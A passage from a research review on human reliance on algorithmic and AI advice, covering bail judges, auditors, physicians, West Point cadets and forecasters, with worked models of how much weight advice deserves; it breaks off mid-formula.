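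An override rate is also a poor measure of resistance, because it depends on where the designers set the threshold. Kentucky's law recommended no money bail in about 90% of cases, but judges had previously chosen that option in only 32%. They were almost certain to override the recommendations often, even if they trusted the risk levels completely. If the legislature had set the threshold to match what judges already did, judges would have overridden fewer recommendations without any change in their attitude to the algorithm.

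Accountability can change how often a judge follows an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they went back to normal. Their decisions did not become noticeably more accurate, since misconduct before trial hardly changed. The judges' expertise and the algorithm were presumably the same throughout, so the shift probably reflects the political risk of a visible mistake.

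If a released defendant commits a crime, it may make the news, but a detained defendant who would have committed none cannot prove it. Many judges mentioned this imbalance in interviews with Stevenson and Doleac. It gives judges who want to avoid blame a reason to follow a recommendation to detain even when they doubt it. A recommendation to release can protect them from blame for a release they already thought was right.

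Lawyers who file invented citations are in almost the opposite situation. They can easily check whether a citation is real, their opponents have every reason to check it too, and the person who signed the document is penalized for a mistake. Some lawyers still don't check, which is over-reliance, though nobody knows how common it is. Whether a judge who rejects a risk score is making a mistake depends on whether the judge had better information, a different but legitimate goal, or only misplaced confidence, and the override looks the same in all three cases.

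## How do auditors respond to AI estimates and decision aids?

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and the auditor tests whether their figures are reasonable. Auditors have therefore usually seen the managers' figure before they see an AI's estimate. That figure can act as an anchor, and managers often have a reason to want it high or low. This earlier anchor complicates comparisons with unaided judgement, because an auditor who never sees the AI's estimate may still have anchored on the managers' figure, and an auditor who rejects the AI's estimate may end up closer to it.

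### The client's figure as an anchor

Practising auditors anchor on numbers even when they are estimating something close to their work. In *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, Collins describes a question that Joyce and Biddle (1981) put to auditors in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing*. Some auditors said whether executives committed serious fraud in more or fewer than 10 of every 1,000 companies audited by the largest accounting firms, then estimated the rate. Their average estimate was about 17 per 1,000. Auditors who started from 200 per 1,000 instead gave an average of about 43.

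The auditors' anchoring index is only about 14%, compared with 41% for the estate agents who valued a house. The auditors probably found 200 per 1,000 too high to take seriously. But a number in the question still more than doubled their estimate of how common fraud is.

In the early 1980s, Kinney and Uecker found signs of anchoring in two ordinary audit tasks: analytical review, in which an auditor compares a recorded figure with the figure they would expect, and estimating from a sample how often a client's controls fail. They suggested that auditors should form an expectation before they look at the client's recorded figure, as in a judgement-first workflow.

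Last year's audit can be an anchor too. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* reports an experiment with audit staff that replicated earlier evidence of harm from workpapers pre-filled with the previous year's entries. But older figures can also help. In *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement*, Presutti (1995) asked practitioners to estimate an error rate from a sample. The previous year's information made them less confident that the sample's error rate was a good guide, and appeared to weaken their anchoring on it.

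In a 1991 review, Smith and Kida concluded that common biases are often smaller when experts do job-related tasks than when students do them. This suggests that expertise helps most on familiar work, and that a general-knowledge question may exaggerate how much an auditor would anchor in an audit. But experience can also create an anchor. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Analysis of Auditors' Perceptions and Over‐reliance on Negative Information*, Morris (1993) found that auditors started from a negative mindset and anchored on it, whereas students had no such starting point. Auditors learn to look for problems, which is useful when a client hides them but can lead auditors to give bad news too much weight.

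### The theory of technology dominance

Accounting researchers studied reliance on intelligent software well before current AI systems. In the 1980s, large accounting firms promoted expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge for other staff to use, but largely gave up on them within about a decade. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why, and to predict when such systems would improve decisions. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) describes the theory and reviews tests of it.

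The theory treats reliance as a matter of degree that depends on four things:

reliance = f(expertise, task complexity, familiarity with the aid, cognitive congruence)

Cognitive congruence means that an aid works through a problem the way the user thinks an expert would. Novices should rely on an aid most, and reliance should fall as they gain experience. Experienced people should still rely on it when the task is hard for them, the aid is familiar and its reasoning resembles their own.

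The four factors do not include whether the aid is right in the case at hand. An aid that reasons like an experienced auditor may also make the same mistakes, and experienced auditors may be less likely to notice them because the aid reasons as they do.

The theory also predicts that relying on an aid much more expert than its user increases the risk of a bad decision, because these systems often depend on the user to collect and interpret the facts. Suppose a user assessing a struggling company must tell the aid whether the company's main customers are likely to stay. A novice who wrongly answers yes may get an optimistic recommendation and lack the knowledge to see that it is unreasonable. An expert is more likely to answer correctly and to question a strange result. Arnold and Sutton therefore expected the best results when experts used the aid as an "electronic colleague", with both contributing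 to the decision.

Arnold and Sutton also predicted that people who used an aid for a long time would lose skills. Sutton and colleagues cite a company that introduced software for corporate tax planning and withdrew it a few years later. The employees who had once done the task could no longer do it. If this happens widely, years of practice with an aid will be a poor measure of expertise, because someone with 20 years' experience may have done little of the difficult work for the last ten.

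### Tests with novices and experts

*Impact of intelligent decision aids on expert and novice decision‐makers' judgments* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2004) is the most direct test. It compared novices and experts in insolvency, which deals with companies that can't pay their debts. According to Sutton and colleagues, the aid made novices overreact and increased the bias in their decisions, while experts used its advice to temper a bias they normally had. The same advice therefore had opposite effects on the two groups, which is a stronger claim than that experts are less swayed.

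Other studies have similar findings. Sutton and colleagues report that tax novices made worse decisions after certain prompts from a system, while experienced people considered the prompts without overreacting. In a 2011 study by Seow, novices assessed a company's internal controls, the procedures it uses to prevent error and fraud. Some used software that led them through a fixed list, and they missed more of the weaknesses not on the list than novices who had to explore for themselves. These were omission errors, like those of the screening readers who missed cancers that the AI had not marked.

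Hampton's 2005 experiment is the only one designed to test all four predictions about reliance together. It supported the predictions for expertise, task complexity and cognitive congruence, but could not test familiarity because all the participants rated their familiarity with the aid as high. The experiment supports the theory's account of when people rely on an aid, which is a separate question from whether reliance improves their decisions.

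The evidence for the theory is less consistent than this list suggests. In a 2010 study by Matthew Jensen and colleagues, novices and law-enforcement professionals used an aid to judge whether people were lying. The novices relied on it much more than the professionals did, and both groups became more accurate. But both tended to ignore the aid when it contradicted them, and the professionals often didn't look at its reasons. The aid therefore did not dominate either group's judgment, and the professionals did not treat it much like a colleague.

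Sutton and colleagues also count Goddard's prescribing experiment as support, and write that the more experienced doctors were less affected, although experience did not clearly reduce negative consultations. They acknowledge that most tests of the theory used experienced people who were not really experts, so many of the tests compare people who have little experience with people who have somewhat more.

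### When the AI contradicts the client

In the best-known audit experiment with AI, auditors accepted too little of the AI's advice, whereas the main risk in the theory is that novices will accept too much. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's estimate when the evidence against it came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist. An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail.

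The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience. They examined a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. A smaller allowance makes profits look larger. The audit firm's evidence implied that the bank had overvalued the property securing its loans and so overstated its profits by $28 million. The bank's managers had used only the two most aggressive of three property price indices, a hint that their estimate was biased, and said they preferred not to change the estimate.

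All participants saw the same evidence from their own firm. Half of the versions attributed it to human valuation specialists and half to an AI system called Amadeus, and the firm endorsed both in the same words. The researchers also varied whether the managers had based their figure on the judgement of loan officers or on detailed market data applied uniformly.

| Source of the firm's evidence | Average correction when managers used staff judgement | Average correction when managers used market data |
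|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.1 million | $19.8 million |
| AI system | $19.9 million | $11.2 million |

The AI label reduced the average correction by $8.6 million when the managers had used market data, but made little difference when their method was obviously subjective. A correction of zero would mean accepting the client's figure and one of $28 million would mean adopting the firm's, so dividing each correction by $28 million gives a weight of advice measured from the client's figure. With market data, the auditors gave the human specialists' evidence a weight of 0.71 and the AI's 0.40.

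Auditors thought the managers' evidence was better when it used market data, whether their own firm's evidence came from an AI or a colleague. But this favourable impression clearly reduced their corrections only when their firm's evidence came from the AI. They apparently needed less reason to side with the client against the AI than against a colleague. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, suggest that auditors use the source as a mental shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking hard about the evidence.

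Some auditors may have held back because they thought managers would be harder to convince with evidence from an AI, and auditors have to discuss any correction with the client. But the effect remained after a statistical adjustment for this belief. The belief may also be outdated for some clients. In *How Do Financial Executives Respond to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, managers whose companies used AI recorded larger corrections when the auditor had used AI than when the auditor had not.

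The difference between the two versions of the managers' method is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered a key feature of the case, 12 of them from the group that saw AI evidence and market data. With everyone included, the effect of the AI label no longer differed significantly between the two versions. Only 4% of the participants had used AI in an audit, so some of the distrust may have come from unfamiliarity. The experiment also did not compare auditors by seniority, and the AI's evidence was never clearly wrong. The results show algorithm aversion among trained professionals, but not whether more expertise would have increased or reduced it.

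### How resisting the AI can make a judgement worse

Suppose a client sets its allowance at $40 million, an AI estimates $68 million, and the right figure is $60 million. The AI is wrong by $8 million and the client by $20 million. An auditor who has only these two figures to go on will end up somewhere between them:

auditor's estimate = client's figure + weight on AI × (AI's estimate − client's figure)

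An auditor who gives the AI a weight of 0.7 arrives at 40 + 0.7 × 28 = $59.6 million, which is almost exactly right. A more sceptical colleague who gives it a weight of 0.4 arrives at 40 + 0.4 × 28 = $51.2 million, which is $8.8 million too low. Although the AI is wrong and the colleague relies on it less, the colleague's error is larger than that of someone who copied the AI's answer. The colleague would be closer than the first auditor only if the right figure were below $55.4 million, the midpoint between their estimates.

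An auditor with a good independent estimate can run into the same problem. Suppose an expert arrives at $57 million before seeing the client's or the AI's figure, then gives that estimate half the weight and the other two a quarter each. The result is $55.5 million. If the expert ignores the AI but still gives the client's figure a quarter of the weight, the result falls to $52.75 million, because the AI's figure no longer partly offsets the client's. The expert would come closest by resisting both anchors and staying at $57 million.

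If an experiment measured only the AI's influence, the sceptics in both examples would therefore appear better protected, although their estimates were worse. To judge whether expertise protects auditors, researchers must also measure how much weight auditors give the client's figure. They need a case with a known right answer too, which is difficult for loan losses and other estimates about the future.

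Scepticism about the AI can be useful when the AI agrees with the client. If the AI had estimated $42 million, perhaps because it relied on the client's own property values, both anchors would have pulled the auditor's estimate too low. Commerford and colleagues tested only evidence that contradicted the client, so their results do not show whether auditors would be equally sceptical of an AI that agreed with the client and so gave them less work.

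### Experienced auditors and AI knowledge

Experienced auditors' distrust of AI may have more to do with how they see their own skills than with the advice. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments with highly experienced auditors. The participants mostly ranked analytical thinking and problem solving among their strongest skills, and data analytics and IT among their weakest. In the first experiment, they wrote about the importance of either a strong skill or a weak one before working on an audit case.

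In the case, a client proposed an aggressive discount rate. This rate converts future income into a present value, so a lower rate makes an asset look more valuable. A human specialist advised that the client's rate was too aggressive, relying heavily on AI in one version of the case and less in the other. Auditors who had just written about a weak skill gave the advice less weight when the specialist relied heavily on AI. They also rated that specialist as less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in both versions. Auditors who had written about a strong skill did not give the AI-reliant advice less weight.

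The first experiment could not show whether one exercise had reduced the distrust or the other had created it. The second added a group that wrote about something neutral, and the auditors who had written about a strong skill gave the AI-based advice more weight than this group did.

Peecher and colleagues interpret the discounting as self-protection by people who fear that their expertise is losing its value. On this view, domain expertise without AI knowledge can make someone less willing to use good advice. The auditors who discounted the specialist looked sceptical about AI, but they were also more accepting of the client's aggressive figure.

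However, the specialist's advice was sound in every version. The writing exercise may have helped auditors judge the advice on its merits, or it may have made them more willing to accept any advice that relied on AI, right or wrong. In the second case, auditors at a firm that adopted the exercise could reject good advice less often but miss more errors.

Helping to build a tool also seems to affect how auditors respond to it. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports that auditors were less likely to follow up on warning signs from data analytics if they had not helped develop the tests. Ignoring those warnings could leave a misstatement undiscovered. How a firm describes its software can also change how much people rely on it. Gies Business (2025) describes a study by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford in which, when an estimate was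 highly uncertain, people relied more on algorithms that could learn.

### Generative AI and wrong output

Early results with generative AI look more favourable to novices than the theory of technology dominance suggests. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes an experiment in which novice and experienced auditors looked for fraud risks. Novices with generative AI identified more relevant risks than experienced auditors without it, and experienced auditors with it identified the most.

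Counting relevant risks mainly measures the benefit of good suggestions. A novice who copies 20 suggestions, 12 of them relevant, will outscore an expert who lists 10 relevant risks and nothing else. In a real audit, the novice's eight irrelevant suggestions would take up time and might distract the team from a serious risk. Still, experienced auditors did better than novices when both had AI, which suggests that expertise helped, either because they recognised the better suggestions or because they added risks of their own.

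Generative AI might also affect auditors' judgement when its output is correct. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test whether automating part of an audit reduces people's motivation and worsens their judgement on the next task. If it does, an auditor could correctly accept everything the AI produced and still do worse work afterwards. A study that looked only at reactions to wrong advice would miss this effect, which would be neither anchoring nor automation bias.

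None of these experiments with AI tested whether partners resist wrong output better than juniors, or whether reviewers catch errors that the people who did the work accepted. Both questions matter because audits have several layers of review. Senior leaders at a firm that took part in the loan-loss experiment said that partners would probably consider a senior's proposed correction when deciding on their own. If the senior proposes $11 million instead of $20 million, that figure becomes a third anchor for the partner, and it already reflects the senior's distrust of the AI. The partner may not know that an AI was involved.

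Auditors may also respond to accountability in different ways. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit*, guidance from a professional body for accountants, stresses that accountants remain accountable when they use AI, including when a tool produces flawed output. An auditor who fears blame could check the AI more carefully, follow it because the firm has approved it, or prefer a human specialist whose reasoning is easier to defend to a regulator. Only more careful checking would make the auditor better at telling right output from wrong.

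## Are specialists less swayed than laypeople in direct comparisons?

Specialists probably change their judgements less than laypeople, but only a few studies have compared the two directly, and none of them matched the groups well. Most experiments compare junior professionals with senior ones. Even the juniors usually have a medical degree or a few years in an audit firm, so a small difference between them and their seniors doesn't show how either group would compare with laypeople.

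Specialists and laypeople are difficult to compare directly. A layperson can't read a brain scan, so they have no correct judgement for wrong advice to overturn. If researchers choose a task that laypeople can do, the specialists' knowledge may hardly matter. Researchers have tried teaching both groups a new task, giving each group its own task, and inventing a disease that nobody has studied. Each approach makes the comparison possible but less informative about domain expertise.

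### Cadets and the public identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university, and the average age in both groups was about 22.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft under time pressure. In most rounds, they then saw a suggestion from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

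The main analysis covered the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the suggestion against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those totals include rounds where the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and familiarity with it.

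There were only two possible answers, so every switch to a wrong one was a negative consultation. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds and the public in 52%, which is close to chance. If both groups did as well in the main rounds as in practice, and half of the advice was wrong, cadets gave up about 10% of their correct first answers and the public about 35%. The cadets' advantage therefore looks larger when measured as a share of each group's correct first answers.

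However, the cadets may have been less swayed because they had learned the task better, not because of their military education. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their answer. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion. However, the similar percentages are poor evidence that the groups were equally averse to algorithms. Only about half of the rounds came with correct advice, so these percentages would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. The researchers defined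 following advice as switching to it, and their count of rejections seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

The cadets switched a little over half as often as the public whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, so their reluctance was not specific to AI. They switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible in general, but it could not help in this experiment because the advisers described as well tested were no more likely to be right.

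The groups also differed in ways that matching on age and education did not remove:

- **Date:** The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so the cadets had had much more opportunity to see AI make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding had changed little, but they did not survey the public again to check.
- **Background:** 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public, and 59% had a scientific or technical education, compared with 36%.
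- **AI knowledge:** Cadets scored about twice as high on a short quiz about AI, and Horowitz and Kahn had linked AI knowledge to automation bias in 2024.

Cadets are also trainees, and all participants learned to identify these aircraft during the experiment. The study compares people with and without a military education rather than experts and novices at the task.

### Skin diagnosis with different explanations

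In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both laypeople and practising physicians, but gave the physicians a much harder task. The 623 laypeople decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in photographs of various skin conditions, with no list of options to choose from. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

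Each person saw 12 images. On average, the AI was right on ten of the laypeople's images and nine or ten of the physicians'. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and confidence level. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Laypeople's overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI, but they did much worse when the AI was wrong.

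| What laypeople saw with the diagnosis | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations made laypeople follow the AI more readily whether or not it was right. They still helped overall because the AI made few errors:

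average change = (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7 points

If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would make them less accurate once the AI was wrong in more than about 39% of cases.

The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to its errors. But without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. The laypeople's accuracy fell 21 points from about 70%, a loss of about 30% of their correct answers. If the physicians had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by only about 3.5 points.

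Accuracy also can't show whether physicians replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. If a physician mistakes Lyme disease for eczema and then adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis of psoriasis, their accuracy doesn't change, so they appear resilient even though they followed the AI completely. Nearly nine in ten first diagnoses were wrong, so such switches could have been common.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, quotes the lead author's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. That is plausible for diseases they know well, but in this experiment their initial diagnosis was usually wrong, and their overall accuracy rose by 21.5 points when they saw the AI's suggestions. They must have adopted many of those suggestions, and the accuracy figures don't show how selective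 they were.

Because the two tasks were not directly comparable, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed as deferential any participant who erred on every image where the AI erred. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

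This measure doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. A physician with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly would get two in a row wrong 78% of the time, even without looking at the AI's answer. A layperson with a 70% chance on the easier task would get both wrong 9% of the time. Students may therefore have appeared more deferential because they knew less about skin disease. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate without AI, because people who know less are more likely to be classed as deferential.

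Physicians also seemed more deferential when they saw the AI's written explanation before making their own diagnosis. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first. But the study had eight combinations of explanation and workflow, with about 19 physicians in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people.

### Physicians treating an invented disease

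In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with "Lyndsay syndrome", an invented disease, so they had no relevant medical knowledge to draw on. A supposed AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

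The classification was meaningless, and the physicians could have discovered this from the results. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was

effectiveness = recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it

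This gives 50 for both types of patient in the first experiment and 0 for both in the second.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
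| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |

The physicians treated supposedly sensitive patients more often and thought the drug worked better in those patients. They averaged more than ten years' experience in both experiments, but most apparently did not use the outcomes to correct the AI. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

Following the AI's labels made its error harder to discover. Physicians in the first experiment gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw what happened without it in only about three. This differs from anchoring on a number because the AI's classification influenced what evidence the physicians collected as well as how they judged the drug.

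A shortage of untreated patients does not fully explain why physicians overrated the drug. In the second experiment, physicians treated an average of about 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. Recovery rates would have been nearly equal, at about eight of the 11 treated patients and 13 of the 19 untreated ones, yet physicians still gave the drug an average rating of 47 out of 100 for this group.

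The difference between the two labels is easier to excuse. Each physician saw a limited number of patients, and chance could easily hide or create a difference of ten percentage points or more between the two types. Someone who expected the classification to be accurate might reasonably continue to trust it somewhat. Vinas and colleagues did not tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI, and note that medical training encourages doctors to follow established classification systems. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes towards AI and their ratings of this system's reliability did not predict how often they gave the drug.

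The physicians' results resemble those of the researchers' 2025 experiments with anonymous internet users. The internet users also treated supposedly sensitive patients more often, rated the drug as more effective for them, and failed to learn from the outcomes. Both groups did this even when the drug was useless.

The similarity suggests that medical training does not make people immune to this kind of mistake, but it doesn't show that physicians and the public were equally susceptible. The 2026 study had no lay group, so nobody measured the difference directly. The researchers also changed the instructions to say explicitly that the classification came from an AI, which could have made the physicians more or less willing to accept it.

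Using an invented disease prevents physicians from relying on what they already know about a real drug, so the experiment can isolate how they learn from new evidence. But it also removes knowledge that is a large part of medical expertise. A cardiologist might reject an AI's claim about a familiar heart drug because it conflicts with how the drug works or with the patient's history. Physicians had no such prior knowledge to draw on for Lyndsay syndrome. The experiment therefore tests whether medical training creates generally better reasoning habits, but not whether medical knowledge helps physicians recognise bad advice in their own field.

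### Forecasters and investors

In an experiment reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), professional forecasters moved less towards algorithmic advice than laypeople did, but this made the professionals' forecasts worse. The professionals worked in US national security and made forecasts regularly. Both groups estimated the probability of events in areas such as business and world politics, saw advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or from other people, and could then revise their estimates.

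Laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, but they discounted human advice too, so their discounting seems to reflect confidence in their own forecasts more than a particular distrust of algorithms.

The professionals' reluctance to take the advice hurt their forecasts because the advice was useful. If it had been misleading, the same reluctance would have protected them. The experiment shows that these professionals were harder to persuade, but not that they could tell when advice was wrong.

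*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found a weaker difference in the same direction for investment advice. In the study, 240 people ranked three similarly attractive drug-company stocks, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and ranked them again. The 88 participants who rated their investment experience as advanced or expert changed their ranking 38.6% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the 152 who called themselves beginners or intermediate.

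The researchers measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each stock would have to move, with a maximum of 4. Participants started an average of 2.65 away from the chatbot's ranking. The self-rated experts moved 0.96 towards it and the others moved 1.40. If both groups started equally far away, the experts covered about 36% of the distance and the others 53%.

Rahman and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory, and neither difference remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The less experienced group did report feeling more influenced, and that difference remained significant after the correction. The self-rated experts may have been right to think that they had moved less, unlike the estate agents who denied that the asking price had affected them.

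However, self-rated experience is a weak measure of domain expertise. People who call themselves experts may be more confident than others without being better investors, and confidence alone could make them stick to their first ranking. The study also couldn't show whether either group made better choices, because it deliberately used stocks with no objectively correct order.

### How far the comparisons agree

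The evidence is reasonably consistent across these studies that specialists are swayed less than laypeople, but the evidence that they make fewer errors after wrong advice depends mostly on the West Point cadets.

| Study | Specialists or trainees | Same task for laypeople? | Were they less swayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Military cadets | Yes, but three years earlier | Yes, after wrong advice |
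| Xu and colleagues | Primary care physicians | No, a much easier one | Unclear, because physicians had few correct answers to lose |
| Vinas and colleagues | Physicians | Nearly, in separate experiments | Both groups made the same kinds of error, but nobody compared the sizes |
| Logg, Minson and Moore | National security forecasters | Yes | Yes, but the advice was useful |
| Rahman and colleagues | Self-rated expert investors | Yes | Probably, but no ranking was correct |

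One possible explanation is that specialists resist advice when they have their own grounds for an answer. Physicians had no such grounds for an invented disease, and they made the same kinds of mistake as the public. The cadets had no special knowledge of the aircraft either, but by the end of the practice rounds they had learned to recognise them better than the public had. If so, expertise would not protect specialists on unfamiliar problems, even within their own profession. But the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, and the forecasters show that people can also resist advice when their own answer is worse.

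None of these studies compared practising specialists with laypeople on the same problems from the specialists' own field, with both right and wrong AI advice and a record of everyone's unaided judgement. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues came closer in some respects, and found that radiologists distinguished right advice from wrong better than other physicians did. But the less specialised group were also doctors, so the experiment can't show how much less resistant laypeople would be than radiologists.

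## Do experts recognise wrong advice, or discount all advice?

An expert who changes their answer less than a novice after wrong advice may have recognised the mistake, or may give less weight to all of the AI's advice. A study that records only reactions to wrong advice can't distinguish between these explanations. Experts can also have a good reason to give the AI less weight, because they are more accurate on their own and so have less to gain from it. A simple model shows how much experts and novices would differ even if both used advice perfectly.

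### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose a person and an AI both estimate a quantity. Neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The final estimate will be most accurate on average if the person uses this weight:

best weight on advice = own error variance / (own error variance + AI error variance)

The error variance is the average squared error, so a typical error of 20 gives a variance of 400. If a novice's typical error is 20 and the AI's is 10, the novice's best weight on the AI's advice is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. An expert with a typical error of 10 is as accurate as the AI, so the expert's best weight is 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5.

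Now suppose that both people start with the right answer and the AI is off by 30. The novice moves 24 points towards the AI's answer and the expert moves 15. The expert ends up more accurate without having noticed anything wrong with the advice. Both people are acting rationally, because over many cases the advice cuts the novice's typical error from 20 to about 9 and the expert's from 10 to about 7, and giving it any other fixed weight would leave them less accurate.

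Overconfidence can produce the same small shift as expertise. A novice who wrongly believes their typical error is 10 will also choose a weight of 0.5 and move 15 points. In an experiment with only wrong advice, this novice would seem as well protected as the expert. But over many cases, the novice's typical error would be about 11 instead of 9.

Someone who could tell from the case itself that the AI was wrong would do better than any of these people, because they would give bad advice a weight near 0 and good advice a higher weight. Evidence that experts recognise wrong advice therefore has to show that they give it less weight than right advice, and a low average weight is not enough. The intensive care physicians in the sepsis simulation showed no significant difference between the two weights, although they said they would have stopped most of the unsafe doses.

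### When the expert and the AI make the same mistakes

A radiologist and an AI that look at the same X-ray may be misled by the same shadow. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight becomes

best weight = (own variance − ρ × own error × AI error) / (own variance + AI variance − 2 × ρ × own error × AI error)

where "error" means the typical error. With a correlation of 0.5, the novice's best weight is (400 − 100) / (500 − 200) = 1. The novice should adopt the AI's answer outright, because the novice's own estimate no longer adds anything useful. The expert's best weight is (100 − 50) / (200 − 100) = 0.5, the same as before, but the advice is less valuable. It reduces the expert's typical error only to about 8.7.

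Shared errors also make small shifts misleading, because a smaller shift can accompany a larger final error. With this correlation, when the AI is off by 30, the expert's unaided estimate will on average be off by 15 in the same direction. The expert then moves halfway towards the AI's estimate, a shift of only 7.5 points, and ends up 22.5 points from the truth. With independent errors, the expert would on average have moved 15 points and ended up 15 from the truth.

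People who overlook the overlap between their evidence and the AI's will read too much into agreement. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. A radiologist puts one patient's chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the AI gives the same figure. If the two had independent evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both estimates are based on the same shadow, the AI's agreement adds no information and the probability is still 80%. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion becomes too sure, and takes the AI's agreement as confirmation even when both have made the same mistake.

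### Radiologists who underweighted an AI and were still misled

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines how radiologists combine an AI's predictions with their own, using the same chest X-ray experiment that Yu and colleagues used to study who benefits from AI. It reports results for 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists judged past cases with or without the AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

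The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they did not ignore it. But their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their error by 4%.

On average, the AI's benefits and harms roughly cancelled out. The AI helped when it gave a condition a probability close to zero, and when the radiologists had been unsure on their own. It made them less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range, and when they had confidently ruled the condition out on their own.

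To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their judgement:

log odds of final judgement = b × strength of AI evidence + d × log odds of unaided judgement

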